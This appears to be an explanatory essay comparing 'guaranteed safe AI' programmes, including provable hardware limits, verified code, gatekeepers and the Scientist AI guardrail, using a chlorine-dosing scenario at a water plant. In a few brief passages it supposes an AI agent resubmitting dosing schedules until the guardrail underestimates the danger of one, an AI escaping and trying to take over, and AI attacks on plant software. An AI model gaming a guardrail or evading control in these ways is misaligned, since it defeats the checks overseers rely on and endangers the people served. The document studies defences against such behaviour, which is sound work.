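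Dalrymple and colleagues define a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

### Scales for models, specifications and verifiers

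The joint paper grades the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data hide the assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, compared with human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
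| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts audit fully | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Randomised tests based on templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | An automated search for bad inputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
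| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want | Such sampling, aimed first at likely faults |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what is still uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | Such a bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts Tegmark and Omohundro's plan at Level 4 for its world model, because the plan calls for proofs that go down to physics. It puts Bengio's approach at Level 2, or Level 4 if the learned model passes additional checks. The paper gives no level for Davidad's design, but his requirement that experts review every addition to the model matches Level 3.

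A proof about pure calculation is at Level 5. For example, a proof that a program correctly finds greatest common divisors needs no model of the world, because the right answer doesn't depend on anything outside the computer. The proof gets the top grade because the question is so narrow, so a high level doesn't mean that a research programme is close to making powerful AI safe.

Bengio's Scientist AI would belong to the family under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, but it wouldn't yet give a strong guarantee. Its neural network should approach the right probabilities as it gets larger and trains for longer, which resembles the eventual coverage of Level 6 on the verifier scale. The definition accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. To reach Level 8, somebody would have to prove how far the network's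 estimates can be from the right probabilities after a finite amount of training.

A system can also combine levels. Engineers might use a very strict model for a sensor and a looser one for the people around it. But a Level 9 proof about a Level 1 simulator would be no more reliable than the simulator.

### The programmes side by side

| | Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware | Verified code | Davidad's gatekeeper | Scientist AI | Self-proving models |
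|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers want to prove | A machine acts only with valid permission | A program meets its specification | A controller keeps the chance of harm below a limit | Risk estimates are cautious enough, and training rarely produces a dangerous predictor | A particular answer is correct |
| Relative to which model | Circuits and, eventually, physics | The programming language and processor | The physical system and its surroundings | Theories weighted by data | The mathematics of the question |
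| Who writes the specification | Regulators and licensing boards | Programmers, often with AI's help | Experts and the people affected | People describe harm, and a network interprets the description | Researchers, as part of the verifier |
| What people must trust | The chip, its clock, the secret keys and whoever holds them | The specification, checker, translation tools and hardware | The world model, specification, checker and hardware | The whole network, its data and their labels | The verifier and its secret random choices |
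| Is the powerful AI deployed? | Yes, on chips that limit it | No, only the code it writes | No, only the controller it trains | Yes, behind a guardrail | Yes, but users rely only on proved answers |
| Levels (model, specification, verifier) | 4, 3, 9 | 5, 3, 9 | 3, 3 to 5, 9 | 2, 2, 6 | 5, 3, 9 |
| What exists in December 2026 | Designs for guarded chips | Proved cryptographic libraries | Certificates for small systems, and an early proof database | Theorems and a small simulation | A small model for greatest common divisors |

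The levels for hardware assume an easy rule, such as a kill switch. A rule about harm to human bodies would need Level 6 or higher. Davidad's design also accepts weaker evidence from long random calculations, which would lower its verifier to Level 6.

Verified code and Davidad's gatekeeper both isolate the powerful AI and release only something smaller that it has made. They differ in what people have to understand. Tegmark wants to turn the AI's skill into readable code, while Davidad wants a readable model of the surroundings and lets the controller remain a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that Davidad's approach may be easier, as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays it well, but they add that this depends on the task. A power grid has no complete list of rules as chess does, so people might find it easier to write down a simple controller than everything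 that could happen on the grid.

### One task: chlorine at a water plant

Suppose a town asks an AI to control the chlorine in its drinking water. Between 0.5 and 4 milligrams per litre must remain when the water leaves the plant. Too little lets bacteria survive, and too much can make people ill. On a normal day, 500 litres flow through the plant every second, and impurities use up 1 milligram of chlorine per litre. To leave 2 milligrams per litre, the pump has to add 3, or 1,500 milligrams a second in total.

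**Hardware that limits the AI.** Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the AI would run on chips that need regular permission from a regulator. The pump would contain a provable contract that never allows more than 2,000 milligrams of chlorine a second, whoever gives the order. Because the contract only checks actions before allowing them, it doesn't protect against an AI that does too little. The AI could still set the pump to 400 milligrams a second, or 0.8 milligrams per litre, and impurities would use up the chlorine before it could kill bacteria.

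**Verified code.** The AI would write a dosing program and a proof that, for every pair of readings, the calculated dose leaves an amount within the limits. People would deploy only the program. If the flow meter broke and showed 1,000 litres a second instead of 500, the program would correctly calculate a dose of 3,000 milligrams a second. The water would get 6 milligrams per litre and leave the plant with 5, which is over the limit, even though the proof is valid.

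In Davidad's gatekeeper approach, the world model could include faulty meters. The certificate would have to cover them, and a monitor could compare the meter's reading with the chlorine measured downstream. If the two disagreed, a backup controller would take over. But a drought could fill the river with rotting plants. Chlorine reacts with the plant matter to form trihalomethanes, some of which may cause cancer after years of exposure. If the model tracked only chlorine and bacteria, the certificate would stay valid and the monitor would detect nothing unusual.

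**A guardrail that estimates harm.** The Scientist AI would have learned from the scientific literature, so it might warn about trihalomethanes even if nobody had put them on a list. But its estimates can be wrong. An AI agent looking for savings could keep submitting dosing schedules until the guardrail underestimated the danger of one.

**Answers with proofs.** The plant's manager could ask a self-proving model for the cheapest way to run a dozen pumps tomorrow within the chlorine limits. The model would return a schedule and a proof that no cheaper schedule meets the limits. If costs and chlorine levels rise in proportion to the doses, this proof can be a short list of numbers that a verifier checks with simple arithmetic. But if a storm muddies the river overnight and the impurities use up 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre instead of the forecast 1, a schedule that adds 3 leaves no chlorine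 in the water. The answer was correct for the forecast, but the manager's question didn't cover a storm.

Some of these protections can prevent harm when another fails. With the broken flow meter, the pump's own limit would cut the dose from 3,000 to 2,000 milligrams a second, which keeps the water at a safe 3 milligrams per litre. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection for this reason. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 times will fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 times if a shared flow meter causes all their failures.

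Of the five protections, only the Scientist AI might stop the trihalomethanes, because only it can respond to a harm nobody has written down. But it is also the only one whose verdict a separate program cannot check.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Water engineers can easily define a safe level of chlorine because public-health officials already set limits for it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes safety as just as important for chatbots and systems that recommend treatments to doctors as for robots, but its meaning is less clear for these systems and depends on the context.

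The joint paper's examples also differ in how precise their specifications are. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification is that both versions do the same thing and that the Rust version has none of the listed types of security hole, which a programmer could start formalising now. For a medical AI, the world model is a model of the human body, and the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, which mostly restates what everyone wants from such a system.

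AI can't yet reliably translate such wishes into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that the translations are usually well-formed but often change the original sentence's meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation would give false assurance.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications when no single one is good enough. This is cautious, but it can rule out every action. Suppose one specification counts bad taste as harm and limits chlorine to 1 milligram per litre, while another counts any avoidable infection as harm and requires at least 1.5. No dose satisfies both, so a gatekeeper that enforced both would never let the AI run the pumps. Somebody has to decide whether taste or infection matters more, which can't be proved.

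Their best answer is to specify the safety of the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but engineers can require that a car never hits anything, and then work out how reliable its vision has to be. This works well when instruments can measure the harm, such as a collision or an unsafe chlorine level. It doesn't work for a chatbot that slowly talks somebody into a bad decision, because no instrument measures that.

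They also argue that the difficulty isn't unique to their approach, since almost any method for making AI safe needs some statement of what the AI should do. But a company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings can use a vague statement because it doesn't promise a guarantee. A proof needs an exact statement, so vagueness is a bigger problem for these programmes than for their rivals.

### Can useful work be certified at a reasonable cost?

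AI has greatly weakened the old objection that formally verifying software takes too much work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Claude wrote a billion lines for the proof assistant Rocq in the process. At the seL4 team's rate, that would take 100,000 person-years. AI may well use more lines than a person would to prove the same thing, but no team of people could have attempted this project.

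Even so, protecting the world's existing software this way would be very expensive, according to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a proposal for philanthropists who want to prepare for AI-assisted cybercrime.

Agents that deal with people and organisations are harder to certify than libraries. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points to a "verifier tax" seen in a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably get the agents to complete their tasks safely. The same could happen at the water plant. If the gatekeeper rejects every risky dose and the AI can't propose a better one, the town still has no clean water and a backup has to provide it.

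The review also lists five properties of an ideal method: it would never approve anything unsafe, never reject anything safe, handle large systems, capture what people mean and keep the agent useful. No existing method has all five. Checking actions as the agent takes them is the most mature method and the only one in commercial use, but it gives guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the effort of a proof can be spread over many uses. A company has to repeat its safety tests for each new model, but a specification for drinking water could serve thousands of plants and every later controller. They are probably right about specifications and proof tools, but world models are less reusable because every plant has its own river and pipes.

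They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. In the most worrying scenarios, an AI reliably succeeds at complicated plans against people's wishes. They argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models.

This clever argument proves less than they need. Proving a plan safe requires a model of everything the plan might damage, not just the things it depends on to succeed. An AI trying to shut down the water plant would have to know how the pumps work. To prove that a dosing plan harms nobody, it would also have to know about trihalomethanes, old lead pipes and patients on dialysis. A dangerous AI's model might also exist only inside its neural network, where no expert could audit it.

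### Would developers accept the limits?

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to have to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Many AI companies are already enthusiastic about formal verification, but as a way to improve their products. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a model formalise the company's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. This use of verification doesn't restrict what the company can sell. A gatekeeper would restrict it a great deal, since customers would get a certified controller instead of access to the model.

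The best reason to expect voluntary adoption is that a guarantee could open new markets. ARIA hopes that proofs will let people trust AI in areas where a person now has to oversee every step. A town that pays operators to watch its pumps day and night might pay well for a controller that can run without supervision. This argument is convincing for water plants, railways and factories, but the makers of general chatbots have little commercial reason to change, because hundreds of millions of people already use their products without any proof.

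For these companies, limits would probably have to come from the law, and other countries would need similar rules. Dalrymple and colleagues point to nuclear treaties, which countries signed partly because each side could verify what the other was doing. Proof certificates could make similar checks possible for AI. But a certificate shows only that a particular system is safe. Its owner could have others, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centres.

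In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed that replacing today's technology with provably safe versions would be very challenging and "may involve great hardship and loss of life". He thinks that more powerful adversaries will make the need obvious while AI makes the proofs practical. That could happen, but a disaster that creates the political will to make the change might be one the proofs were supposed to prevent.

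### Does it help to prove only part of a system?

Much of the current work verifies small parts of much larger systems. One example is Keystone, a project that ARIA funds through its cybersecurity call, with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that Keystone will build software for running language models in data centres, with machine-checked proofs that it works correctly. The worry is that attackers could make a service unavailable, or that one customer's data could leak to another on the same GPU. The proofs would not cover what the model tells people, so a server proved correct could still deliver harmful advice.

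Critics can fairly say that attackers will go around whatever is proved. Somebody who wanted to poison a town's water could exploit a bug in the treatment plant's software, steal a password or bribe an employee. Proving the software correct prevents only the first of these.

Software vulnerabilities may be the most important way in to close when the attacker is an AI. A bug in a widely used pump controller would let the AI attack every plant with that controller at once, whereas it would have to find a password or a corrupt employee at each plant separately. Rob McHenry of DARPA has argued that formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure, according to Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure*. That is optimistic, given how many faults in verified systems turned up in their unproved parts.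 But a large reduction would still make simultaneous attacks on thousands of plants much harder, and it wouldn't require the AI's developer to cooperate.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that protecting a power grid against ordinary criminals is worthwhile only until further protection costs more than it saves. If a superintelligent AI might escape and try to take over, much more spending on protection is justified, so partial guarantees are useful even to people who think nobody will ever prove a powerful AI safe.

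Partial guarantees can also do harm if people misunderstand them. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but says that hearing somebody has verified a system doesn't give him much confidence, because people mean so many different things by it. If the town's officials heard that the plant was "verified", they might stop sending water samples to a laboratory, and then nobody would find the trihalomethanes.

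Engineers in other industries deal with this by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in such an argument, alongside others such as expert judgement. It raises the questions of whether the verified model matches the system people built and which assumptions the proof depends on. A safety case for the water plant would include the proof about the pump, a chemist's assessment of the river and a schedule for the laboratory samples. It would also show that the proof doesn't replace the samples, in case somebody later proposed cutting them to save money.
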